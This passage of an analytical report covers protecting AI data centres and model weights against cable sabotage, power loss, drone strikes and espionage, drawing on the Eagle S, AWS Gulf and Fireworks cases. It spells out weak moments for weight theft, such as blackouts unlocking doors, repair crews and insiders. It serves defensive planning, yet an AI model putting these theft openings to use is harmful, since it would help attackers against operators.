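This verdict came after the officials expressed their doubts, but it does not refute them, because a crew can act intentionally without orders from a government. Intent in Finnish law also does not always require a wish to do damage. The Eagle S prosecutors thought it enough that the officers considered the damage certain or likely. Carelessness and recklessness therefore probably explain more of the anchor cases than Russian orders do. That judgement deserves only moderate confidence, because a competent saboteur would try to make the damage look accidental.

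A data centre needs a spare cable whether cable damage is accidental or deliberate. The cause matters more for its guards, because a saboteur can time the damage to coincide with a break-in, which an accident would do only by chance. There is also much less doubt about intent when someone sets fire to a cable bridge on land than when a ship damages a cable at sea, since a ship can drag its anchor by accident.

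### Why prosecutions fail

A coastal state's criminal law applies in full only in its territorial waters, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. In its exclusive economic zone, which extends beyond those waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the state controls fishing and energy resources, but foreign ships keep most of the freedoms of the high seas. Cables between countries often cross this zone. A ship there is mainly under the authority of its flag state, the country that registered it, which may have no interest in a foreign cable.

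The Eagle S, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, did all its damage in Finland's exclusive economic zone. At 12.26 pm on Christmas Day 2024, its anchor broke Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. When Finnish authorities contacted the ship at 3.20 pm, two officers said both anchors were up and secure. The ship sailed on and broke four telecoms cables between 6.04 and 6.44 pm. The crew raised the anchor chain only when the authorities ordered them to. The authorities then directed the tanker into territorial waters, where armed units boarded it.

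#### The district court's dismissal

The captain and two other officers went on trial in Helsinki in 2025. The court had to decide whether Finnish law covered acts outside Finnish waters. Under the Finnish criminal code, an offence also takes place where its consequences occur, so prosecutors could claim jurisdiction based on the harm in Finland.

The most serious charge, aggravated criminal mischief, required particularly serious danger to something like the energy supply. A lawyer for the grid company Fingrid compared the loss of Estlink 2 to the loss of a nuclear power station. But the court found that, at worst, it could have caused higher prices and local power cuts of a few hours, and only if other equipment had also failed in cold, windless weather. The cable was carrying power out of Finland when it broke. The disturbance to telecoms was minor because traffic took other routes. So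 a country that has prepared well for a broken cable may find this charge harder to prove.

Two other charges, aggravated criminal damage and interference with communications, could rest on economic loss, which Finnish companies had clearly suffered. The obstacle to these was Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows only the flag state or the accused person's own country to prosecute after a collision or "any other incident of navigation". The convention does not define that phrase. The court decided that it covered a falling, dragging anchor, relying partly on a 1956 commentary that included damage to cables and on an arbitration ruling that the damage must be related to a ship's movement or manoeuvring.

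Prosecutors replied that the article did not protect intentional crimes, but the court found no support for this in the article's wording. Article 113 requires states to make it a crime for their own ships and people under their jurisdiction to break cables, and the court read this as limiting Finland's powers over foreigners. The court dismissed the case in October 2025 and ordered the Finnish state to pay the officers about €193,000 in legal costs. Any prosecution was now up to the Cook Islands, Georgia or India.

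#### The appeal

On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously ruled that Finland could try the officers. It agreed that the consequences brought the acts under Finnish law, according to *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. It disagreed about Article 97, holding that the anchor's first fall could count as an accident but the crew's conduct after the false answer at 3.20 pm could not.

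This reasoning may not cover the largest loss, the damage to Estlink 2, which the Eagle S broke almost three hours before the call. The cable's owners are claiming about €105 million, including €55.3 million for repairs, while Elisa, which owns two of the four telecoms cables, claimed about €287,000. If the trial goes ahead, the officers may be tried mainly for the less expensive damage.

They may not appear in court in person, since all three have left Finland. The Supreme Court could also reverse the ruling. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported that the court had received a request for leave to appeal by late October. If the ruling stands, states will be able to prosecute more cases of cable damage in international waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*.

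The Fitburg case went faster. The trial began on 8 September 2026, with six hearing days planned, according to Helsingin käräjäoikeus' hearing notice, *Käsittelytiedote* (2026). The same district court had dismissed the Eagle S case, but it accepted jurisdiction here because the offences were intentional and their consequences occurred in Finland. Travel bans had kept both defendants in the country. The captain was sentenced to three and a half years in prison and the crew member to two years and ten months, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable Sabotage* (2026). The convictions could still be overturned if the Supreme Court decides that Article 97 also applies to intentional acts.

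#### What a host can expect from its courts

Many cases never reach a court. The Newnew Polar Bear left the Baltic before investigators could detain it. The Yi Peng 3 waited between Denmark and Sweden for about a month, but China would not let the Swedish prosecutor aboard, and the ship then left. German law plainly applies in Berlin, but the police first have to find the arsonists. Hackers who work from Russia can avoid arrest by staying there.

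Punishment also reaches only the crew. The Fitburg's captain and a crew member must together pay about €1.9 million in damages, which they may be unable to do, and Finland has released the ship. If anyone ordered the damage, that person has faced no penalty. A host country therefore shouldn't expect strict laws to deter a foreign government.

A coast guard that responds quickly protects cables better. The Eagle S broke its next cable two hours and 44 minutes after its officers answered the authorities, so a team that boarded within two hours could have saved all four telecoms cables. The appeal court noted that only the authorities' intervention kept the ship from cutting more. Finland practised boarding a vessel in September 2026. A developer considering a coastal site should ask the host how long boarding a ship would take on a winter night and who would have to authorise it.

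### Two power lines, two cables and 48 hours of fuel

Suppose a 230-megawatt site, the size OpenAI announced for Narvik, has two power lines, two fibre cables and enough fuel to run for 48 hours. The lines, cables and fuel are assumptions, not a description of what Nscale is building.

Suppose also that each power line and each cable fails once in ten years on average. This rate is a reasonable starting point for cables. The world's roughly 1.5 million kilometres of submarine cable have about 200 faults a year, or one for every 7,500 kilometres, so a 750-kilometre cable would fail about once in ten years. The rate for power lines is a guess. Suppose too that repairs take two weeks for a cable and five days for a power line, slightly longer than they took after the January fire in Berlin.

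If failures are independent, the site loses both power lines only when one fails while the other is under repair. The two lines together average 0.2 failures a year. The chance that the remaining line fails during the five-day repair is 0.1 × 5/365, or about 0.14 percent. Multiplying this by the 0.2 failures gives 0.00027 double outages a year, or one in about 3,650 years. The same calculation for the cables gives one in about 1,300 years.

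An anchor or an arsonist can cut both lines at once. If one failure in ten takes out both, the site loses both at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once a century.

| How failures happen | Site loses both power lines | Site loses both cables |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Once in about 3,650 years | Once in about 1,300 years |
| One in ten hits both routes | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |
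| Every failure hits both routes | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |

An event expected once a century has about a 10 percent chance of happening in ten years of operation, compared with 0.3 percent for two independent power lines. Most of the benefit of a second line therefore depends on where it runs.

The Fitburg case is a rough check on the assumption of one in ten. The ship's chain crossed nine power and telecoms cables and a gas pipeline, but damaged only two of the ten. If a site had relied on two of these lines, chosen at random, and one had been damaged, the chance that the other was damaged too would have been one in nine. Power cables on a single bridge, as in Berlin, are closer to the bottom row of the table.

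Maps of the routes can make power and data look more independent than they are, because grid companies often run optical fibre inside the wire along the top of their pylons. A site with two power lines and two data cables may therefore have only two sets of pylons, and one fire could cut power and data together. The host's grid company knows where the routes meet, so the developer should see the company's maps before sending any weights. Few people should have copies of those maps, because they would also help a saboteur.

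Breaks can also come in quick succession. C-Lion1, the only direct cable between Finland and Germany, broke in November 2024 and again on Christmas Day, less than six weeks later. At the world's average rate, a cable of its length, about 1,170 kilometres, would break once every six or seven years. A saboteur could deliberately cut one route while the other was under repair.

#### How long the fuel lasts

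At full load the site would use 11,040 megawatt-hours in 48 hours. Diesel generators need about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the tanks would have to hold about 2.8 million litres. To keep going after that, the site would need a 36,000-litre road tanker about every 38 minutes. A town the size of Narvik probably could not arrange this at short notice in January.

The fuel would have run out 12 hours before the end of Berlin's September 2025 blackout and less than halfway through the one in January 2026. If an attacker destroyed the site's main transformer, replacing it could take more than a year unless the operator had a spare.

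Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months, but the Finnish grid had other sources of power, and Fingrid said the break did not affect the operation of the country's electricity system. The Finnish energy authority's worst case was a series of planned local blackouts, each lasting a few hours at most. A 48-hour fuel reserve would easily cover any one of these. Such a reserve is adequate for a shortage on the national grid, but not if someone destroys the site's own connection.

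The operator can make the fuel last much longer by shutting down the AI chips. If the locks, cameras, alarms and guards' radios need 2 megawatts, a generous allowance, the same tanks could supply them for 230 days. A contract that promises customers 48 hours of service may lead the operator to burn all the fuel in two days, leaving the security systems without power on the third. The operator should therefore reserve part of the fuel for security, in separate tanks with their own generators.

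In the November 2024 case, the broken cable took about ten days to repair. During such a break, a site with enough fuel could still power its machines, but it could not renew decryption keys that come from the home state. A satellite link could deliver the keys but could not carry all the model's answers to customers. Weights could also leave over this link, so the egress limit has to apply to it too.

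Cable repairs can take longer outside Europe. In February 2024, a cargo ship hit by Houthi forces drifted through the Red Sea with its anchor down and probably broke three cables. Repairs took months, partly because the repair ship needed permission from rival authorities in Yemen. In September 2025, cable breaks near Jeddah slowed internet traffic in the United Arab Emirates and on Microsoft's cloud service. An estimate of two weeks for repairs could be far too optimistic for the campus in Abu Dhabi.

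### What an outage means for the weights

There is no public evidence that anyone has used a blackout to steal model weights. Damage from an anchor or a fire under a cable bridge does not copy any files, so most of the cases in the table could be ignored if theft were the only concern.

The Polish case is less reassuring. CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, reported that the intruders at the heating plant had been inside its systems for a long time and had stolen information about its operations before they tried to destroy data. At other sites they damaged the controllers' firmware. An attacker with enough access to shut down a machine can often also copy data from it or change its software. After such an attack, a data centre should check its weights and code against clean copies before it serves customers again, even if that lengthens the outage.

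A simple power cut can also help a thief. Fire rules commonly require electric locks on escape routes to open when the power fails. Backup batteries for cameras and sensors run down, and staff may miss an intruder alert among hundreds of simultaneous fault reports. Two extra guards at each entrance would help, but they must be able to reach the site, and the police will be busy elsewhere in a regional blackout.

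Repairs can also put the weights at risk. A burnt switch room needs electricians and generator mechanics within hours, and those on call may work for firms that nobody at the site has dealt with. The manager then has to choose between a longer outage and letting strangers into rooms near the weights. Anyone who knew which company held the emergency contract could get a job there and wait for an outage, or cause one. The safest arrangement is to keep power equipment outside the secure area, so that repair workers never have to pass the servers.

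An operator losing revenue would be under pressure to move the model to another site. A strict egress limit would make the transfer take months, so an operator in a hurry would have to lift the limit or put the weights on portable drives. Either would remove one of the site's best protections when its cameras might not be working. An encrypted spare copy, prepared in advance at another site, avoids the need to do either.

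Restarting the site is risky too. Thousands of chips request their keys at about the same time, and some will fail attestation because the outage damaged them or because a technician replaced a part. Staff who have been awake for two days may be tempted to approve these chips by hand. A chip that someone had tampered with during the repairs would look much like one that failed for an ordinary reason. The key server should withhold keys from every chip that fails, and the developer should accept that the site will reopen at reduced capacity.

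Few of these measures are expensive, but they are easy to neglect if the people who plan for outages never talk to the people who guard the weights. The operator could test for neglect by switching off the site's main power one night without telling the guards and sending someone to check whether the doors still keep intruders out.

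## Planning for armed attack and the loss of a site

Spare cables and fuel are little help if a missile hits the data centre itself. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

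### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On the afternoon of 1 March, something struck an AWS building in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. AWS at first blamed "objects". It did not name drones until nearly 36 hours after its first report of trouble, according to The Stack.

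Drones hit two buildings in the UAE directly, and one landed near a third building in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, points out that the company's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders and do nothing against missiles. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, reports that the outages affected three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem.

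Iran gave several reasons for its attacks. In March its Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to find out how data centres support enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, partly to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. On 2 April the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain centre in retaliation for "assassinations", according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* reported that Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack.

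The claims from July are less well supported. On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain, this time in response to an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). No independent evidence supported this, and AWS's Bahrain service had already been offline for months, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Guards claimed at least two further attacks on an Amazon "intelligence data centre" there, according to NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain*. Amazon did not comment on any of these claims.

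It is sensible for a developer to keep military customers off a site to make it less of a target, but this is probably not enough. In April Iran also threatened Apple, Meta and other American companies, and its armed forces released a video with a map showing the previously undisclosed location of Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Attacks on the base could therefore damage the site even if Iran had no interest in AI.

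On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE region (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS has not said how much data the others lost.

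### Why nearby backups failed

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate groups of data centres. The zones are within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. A customer who uses two zones can stay online if one has a fire or a power cut. But drones can reach every building in an area that size on the same day, and the attack knocked out two of the three UAE zones at almost the same time.

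The surviving zone could not take over the whole load. Suppose three equal zones each run at 60 percent of capacity. If one fails, the other two can carry its load by running at 90 percent. If two fail, the last would have to run at 180 percent.

Bahrain's service failed more slowly. The March strike impaired one zone, and the whole region went offline only when a second zone failed in April. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports AWS's statement that the damage exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS had told customers in Bahrain in early March to move their data out, and they had some weeks to do it, but some legally could not. Christian explains that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for the local buildings to recover.

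Model weights are easier to protect from loss than bank records, because the developer keeps the original in its home country. The exception is anything made at the site, such as a version of the model that a local bank has adapted using its own records. The host's data laws might treat that version as the bank's data and forbid a copy abroad. The bank should settle this with the regulator before adapting the model, because otherwise the only copy could be at a site within range of Iranian drones.

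### How the UAE and Finland responded

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the 5-gigawatt campus soon after the first attacks, six people told Reuters. The original plan was for a single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. The revised plan would spread data centres across the country, some of them underground. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, which the UAE has only in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

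G42, which leads the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. This may be consistent with the report, because Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to go ahead in Abu Dhabi with some modifications. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to final, or how it would affect costs and timing. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the country may also put parts of Dubai's new airport underground.

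Finland has suffered no such strikes but is drawing conclusions from them. On 30 November 2026 an independent expert group advised the foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, that Finland should lead in hardened data centres, including underground ones. Nordic Defence Sector's *Expert group urges Finland to build hardened data centres* (2026) reports that the proposals are not binding and that the group wants the government to say within six months which it will adopt.

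The group also wants the state to prepare 50 sites that data centre companies can rent, mainly to speed up permits, according to Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026). The two proposals would work well together if the permits specified the hardening, because thick walls and buried halls, like the shielding in the SL5 draft, are hard to add later. If the permits left it out, Finland would mostly get ordinary data centres sooner, at addresses anyone could look up.

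### What each kind of hardening stops

The entries below are engineering judgements rather than results from the Gulf, where no hardened AI data centre has yet been through an attack.

| Measure | What it stops | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast-resistant concrete | Fragments, near misses, small drones | Heavier walls, roof and foundations | Equipment outside; the halls too, if a large missile hits |
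| Halls underground or in a mountain | Most drones and missiles | Excavation and a later opening date | Entrances, air intakes, substation, cooling |
| Interceptors and jamming | Some incoming drones and missiles | Crews on duty day and night; interceptors that can cost far more than the drones | Whatever gets through a large attack; falling debris |
| Spare power and cooling | Long outages after partial damage | Equipment that is idle most of the time | The halls with the chips |
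| Dispersal over several sites | Loss of all capacity in one attack | More buildings, guards and technicians | Every building, as much as before |

Rock protects the chips better than anything else on the list, but the site still needs power and cooling, and the equipment for both usually stays above ground. Almost all the power a chip uses turns into heat, so the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will produce about 200 megawatts of heat. Removing it by evaporating water would take around 7 million litres a day. The alternative is a large field of fans and radiators in the open air. If a drone destroys the power supply or the cooling system, the chips have to shut down within minutes, however deep they are. A site with a limited budget may therefore do better to buy walls between its transformers, and a spare transformer stored some distance away, before paying for a tunnel.

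Weights are also harder to steal from a buried site, because it has few entrances to watch and rock weakens the radio signals that computers give off. Burial does not stop a technician who is allowed inside. Air defence makes theft easier, because it brings soldiers of the host state close to the weights, and perhaps inside the fence. The hosting agreement has to specify who pays for these soldiers.

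#### The price of dispersal

Covering one guard post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. A single campus with ten posts therefore needs 50 guards, while five smaller sites with six posts each need 150. Each smaller site also needs its own police response and its own vetted technicians. A small country may not have enough suitable guards for all five sites, leaving some to hire candidates the others rejected.

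If all five sites hold the same model, a thief can target the least secure site. The developer can avoid much of this risk by spreading its chips across all five but keeping the frontier model's weights at one or two well-guarded sites. The others could run older or open-weight models. An attack on the main site would then interrupt the frontier service, but customers could fall back on a weaker model in the same country.

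### How many copies to keep

Each additional copy of the weights makes it less likely that an attack will destroy them all, but gives thieves another target. To see how quickly the benefit shrinks, suppose that each site has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed in a year and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen. Suppose also that when one site in a war zone is destroyed, each further site in that zone has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed too.

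| Copies | All destroyed, sites far apart | All destroyed, sites in one war zone | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.25% | 3% |

With distant sites, the second copy cuts the risk of total loss by 4.75 percentage points and adds about one point of theft risk. The third cuts the risk of total loss by only 0.24 points and adds about another point of theft risk, so it is worth having only if losing the model would be at least about four times as bad as having it stolen. These percentages are invented, and a developer should use its own. But unless sites are very likely to be destroyed, the distance between copies matters more than the number of copies. In this example, three copies in one war zone are five times as likely to all be lost as two copies far apart.

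Encrypted copies of the weights add less theft risk than readable ones, so the sites that matter most are those that hold keys or readable weights. These include every data centre that runs the model, and a released model may already run in a dozen.

For a released model, a reasonable rule would be:

- The developer keeps two permanent encrypted copies in the home state, far enough apart that one attack cannot destroy both.
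- It stores a third encrypted copy abroad only if no other site already runs the model and customers cannot wait for a delivery. Under a strict egress limit, a courier with an encrypted drive may be faster than the network. The third copy has to be outside the region at risk. For a site in Abu Dhabi, that rules out Bahrain.
- The host site keeps the one encrypted file that its chips need for a restart, and no other backup.
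- Every stored copy has its own key, and the key server in the home state holds them all. In case the server is lost, the developer also splits each key into five parts, using a standard method in which any three parts rebuild the key and two reveal nothing. Five of its employees in different cities hold one part each. The operator and the host state hold none.
- When the developer withdraws the model from a site, it destroys the file there and the key to it.

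Unreleased research weights should have only the two copies at home. A developer that lost them could repeat the training run if necessary, but it could never undo a theft.

### The hours after an attack

An explosion can give a thief or saboteur an even better opportunity than a power cut. It can break walls as well as disable cameras, and it brings dozens of strangers into the building, nearly all of them for legitimate reasons. The developer and the operator should agree on a procedure and rehearse it beforehand, because the people on site will be dealing with more urgent problems.

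1. **First minutes: stop and erase the keys.** The operator telephones the developer at once, without waiting to learn what hit the building. The key server in the home state stops issuing keys to the site, and no single person can restart it. Chips without power lose the readable weights from their memory, usually within seconds or minutes. Chips in an undamaged hall may still be running, so the developer orders them to erase their keys and clear their memory. If the connection is down, they do so by themselves when blast or intrusion sensors have also gone off. A lost connection alone should not trigger this, since cables are easy to cut.

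2. **First hour: let the rescuers in.** Staff leave, and firefighters and ambulance crews enter without searches or escorts. The fire service may cut all power, as it did in the UAE, including any generators set aside for the security systems. Cameras at the exits therefore need their own batteries, and the erasure in the first step must not depend on the building's power. Guards move to the outer fence, far enough away to survive a second strike, and record who goes in and out.

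3. **Same day: take control of the exits.** Once nobody is trapped and the fire is out, everyone uses one gate. Guards search people and vehicles on the way out, including official ones. The host's army may want to collect missile fragments and its bomb disposal teams may need to clear the halls. Both are legitimate requests, and both would be excellent cover for an intelligence officer, so two people accompany each team and one of them works for the developer.

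4. **First days: account for every drive and chip.** The developer keeps the inventory at home, since a copy in the building may burn. Staff mark each item as working, damaged or missing. A missing item counts as stolen until someone finds it or identifies its remains. If a drive is missing, the developer destroys the key to the encrypted file on it and uses a new key for any later copy. It also takes missing chips off the key server's approved list, because a thief who extracted a chip's built-in secret might be able to forge its attestation. With 30,000 chips, the number planned for Narvik, five teams that each checked one chip a minute would need 100 hours. Checking unopened racks by their seals would be much quicker.

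5. **Following weeks: supervise the salvage.** Insurers, demolition crews and scrap dealers arrive. The developer has the drives that held weights shredded on site, and lets no damaged chip leave without its approval. Customers may want specialists to recover data from broken drives, and AWS was still trying to restore data six months after the strikes. The operator should therefore keep customers' data and weights on separate drives from the start, so that a recovery firm can take the first without getting the second.

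6. **From the first hour: restore the service somewhere else.** The developer sends customers to other sites, which load the model from a clean copy. It never uses drives from the damaged building for this, because someone may have altered them. The other sites need enough free chips, and these will be hard to find on the day. A cloud executive whom Haranas interviewed stressed how scarce AI computing capacity already is. The developer should reserve some in advance and decide which customers get it first, or offer a smaller model until there is room.

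The operator will want to reopen quickly, but the developer should be slow to agree. Within two days of the drone strikes, AWS warned of a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several months, and Bahrain had lost its second zone. Weights should return to a damaged site only after the attacks have stopped and the developer has inspected the building as if it were new, including any walls that contractors rebuilt while the alarms were off.

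## Estimating the risk of espionage

It was widely known within hours that Amazon's buildings in the Gulf had been hit. There is much less evidence of espionage, because a spy who copies model weights tries to leave no sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. It also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, and that some developers have made no public security commitments.

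Leaks are different from espionage. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download.

### The Fireworks breaches

The closest case since then is Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. It first reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026). A month later it admitted that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (the last meaning unfinished weights) in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

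A company has confirmed that criminals accessed model weights, though there is no public sign that any of the weights belonged to a frontier model. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model.

The hackers who breached the AI company Fireworks seem to have come across the weights while looking for something else. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they were a well-known criminal group after money. Such groups steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill.

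A second break-in at Fireworks began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. A day later they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks noticed the same day, but customers' data had already been exposed. Narvik will have at least as many layers of providers. If OpenAI leases capacity there through Microsoft, its weights will depend on the security of both Microsoft and Nscale.

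Theft from one customer, the coding company Cursor, also resulted in tampering. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from coding agents. Credentials left in those records led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

### Why a theft might stay secret

Uber was another victim of the Fireworks breach. The attacker used valid credentials to read driving licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. A thief who logs in as an authorised engineer and copies weights slowly might also look like a normal user.

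A developer that discovers a theft has good reasons to keep quiet, chiefly how its customers and investors might react. The law seldom requires disclosure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice should report any theft of weights within days, but to the EU's AI Office rather than the public. An intelligence service that learned of a theft from an informant would probably say nothing, to protect the informant. A government that stole a model could use it internally for years without releasing anything that revealed the theft.

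The lack of public cases is weak evidence that the risk of theft is low. As a rough calculation, suppose that 12 sites have held frontier weights for three years, and that one theft in five becomes public. If each site had a 1 percent chance of theft a year, the figure used in the example about spare copies, there would be a 93 percent chance of no public case by now. At 10 percent a year, the chance would still be 48 percent. A developer therefore cannot tell from the lack of public cases whether its annual risk is 1 percent or 10 percent.

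There is weak evidence that the main Chinese AI companies do not have stolen American weights. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse six of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of sending American models millions of requests since at least late 2024 and training their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. A company that already had the weights would have less need to do this. But a Chinese intelligence agency could have a copy without sharing it. Distillation gives these companies a way to copy some of the models' abilities without stealing weights from a data centre.

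### Long intrusions in energy and telecoms

Power and telephone companies have more experience of state hackers than AI companies do. The best-known groups are two sets of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon breaks into American utilities and transport networks, probably so that it can disrupt them in a crisis. It mostly uses the administration tools already on a victim's computers, so its activity resembles routine maintenance. Salt Typhoon breaks into telecoms networks to collect call records and, for some politicians and officials, the calls themselves.

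| Intrusion | How long it lasted | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon at a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts | More than 300 days, until November 2023 | The FBI, which telephoned the utility |
| Volt Typhoon elsewhere in US infrastructure | At least five years at some victims | American agencies and security companies |
| Salt Typhoon at US telecoms companies | Probably one to two years | Partly government staff who had seen the same hackers on federal networks |
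| Hackers using an unknown flaw in software that Norwegian ministries shared | About three months, from April to July 2023 | The Norwegian government's own IT service |
| Salt Typhoon at Norwegian organisations | Not public | Norway's domestic security service, PST, disclosed it in February 2026 |

These campaigns have continued. In August 2026, American agencies warned about another China-linked group, QTFY, that targets the military and critical infrastructure, according to AHA's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026).

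An intruder who went unnoticed for 300 days, as in Littleton, would have time to steal a 2-terabyte model even through an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, since the transfer would take about six months. Such a strict limit is worth having only if somebody finds the intruder sooner than that, or if the weights have lost their value by then.

Littleton's utility was too small to find the hackers itself, and was lucky that the FBI was looking for them and called. A site in Narvik would depend on a similar call from the Norwegian security services. PST did not name Salt Typhoon's Norwegian victims, so it is unclear whether they included power or telecoms companies. An intelligence service that hacked a telephone company could not read the site's encrypted traffic, but it could learn where the night-shift technicians live and whom they call when they are short of money.

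#### The Norwegian warning of October 2026

On 27 October, Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) raised the country's cyber risk level to high. It had never published the level before. Successful operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled in six months, and many had serious consequences, according to InternetUA's *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026). NSM said the defence and space industries, critical infrastructure, and companies that supply services to organisations important for national security were at high risk.

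InternetUA gives no starting figure for the tripling, which could mean a rise from 5 to 15 or from 500 to 1,500. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Still, the authority had kept its assessments secret for years, so its decision to publish one suggests that it considers the threat serious. It recommends phishing-resistant logins, up-to-date inventories and replacing old equipment, all of which are basic measures. If the organisations around Narvik still need this advice, the site's local suppliers are probably the easiest route for an attacker.

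PST is responsible for identifying spies in Norway, according to NSM's *Risiko 2026* (2026). In its February assessment, PST treated Russia, China and Iran as the main threats and described the security situation as the most serious since the Second World War. The assessment covers the whole country, so a developer cannot use it to work out the risk to a single building.

### Spies with a reason to be there

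Hackers are only half of the problem. Four recent cases involve people who had permission to be where they were, or appeared to.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying documents about the company's AI chips and data centre software in May 2022. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), American prosecutors indicted him in 2024, accusing him of sharing trade secrets with two Chinese companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

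Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023 but accepted his explanation at first. It searched his earlier activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. By then, about 19 months had passed since the uploads began, even though Google has one of the best security teams in the world. A small host country would not have noticed the uploads either, since the documents never passed through its territory. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States to make it look as if he was at work. A small host might have caught this, because a guard in a building with 40 staff would know who was missing.

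The second case is closer to the threat a data centre faces. In 2024, a Norwegian guard at the American embassy in Oslo offered his services to Russia and Iran because he was angry about American support for Israel. He gave them floor plans, security routines, and the names and car registrations of embassy staff. Russia paid him €10,000, and Iran paid him 0.17 bitcoin, then worth about the same. The two payments together were less than the price of one high-end AI chip. PST arrested him after about eight months, and in October 2025 an Oslo court sentenced him to three years and seven months in prison.

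In this case the host country did notice, but an embassy is an obvious target that PST already watches, and a data centre owned by a British company may not be. Vetting the guard when he was hired would not have helped much, because his motive probably arose after he got the job.

Mikhail Mikushin, whom investigators identified as an officer in Russian military intelligence, joined the peace studies centre at the university in Tromsø, about 150 kilometres north of Narvik, in 2021. He posed as a researcher named José Assis Giammaria, with Brazilian papers, two Canadian universities on his CV and an interest in Arctic security, and he did not ask for a salary. PST arrested him in October 2022, and he returned to Russia in the prisoner exchange of August 2024, before any trial.

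Norway caught him after about a year, while Canada had apparently not caught him in several years. How PST identified him is not fully public, and an allied service may have helped. His cover went back more than a decade. Russia would not use such an agent as a cooling technician, but it might well place him at a university that trains the technicians, or at a consultancy that advises the municipality on the site's security.

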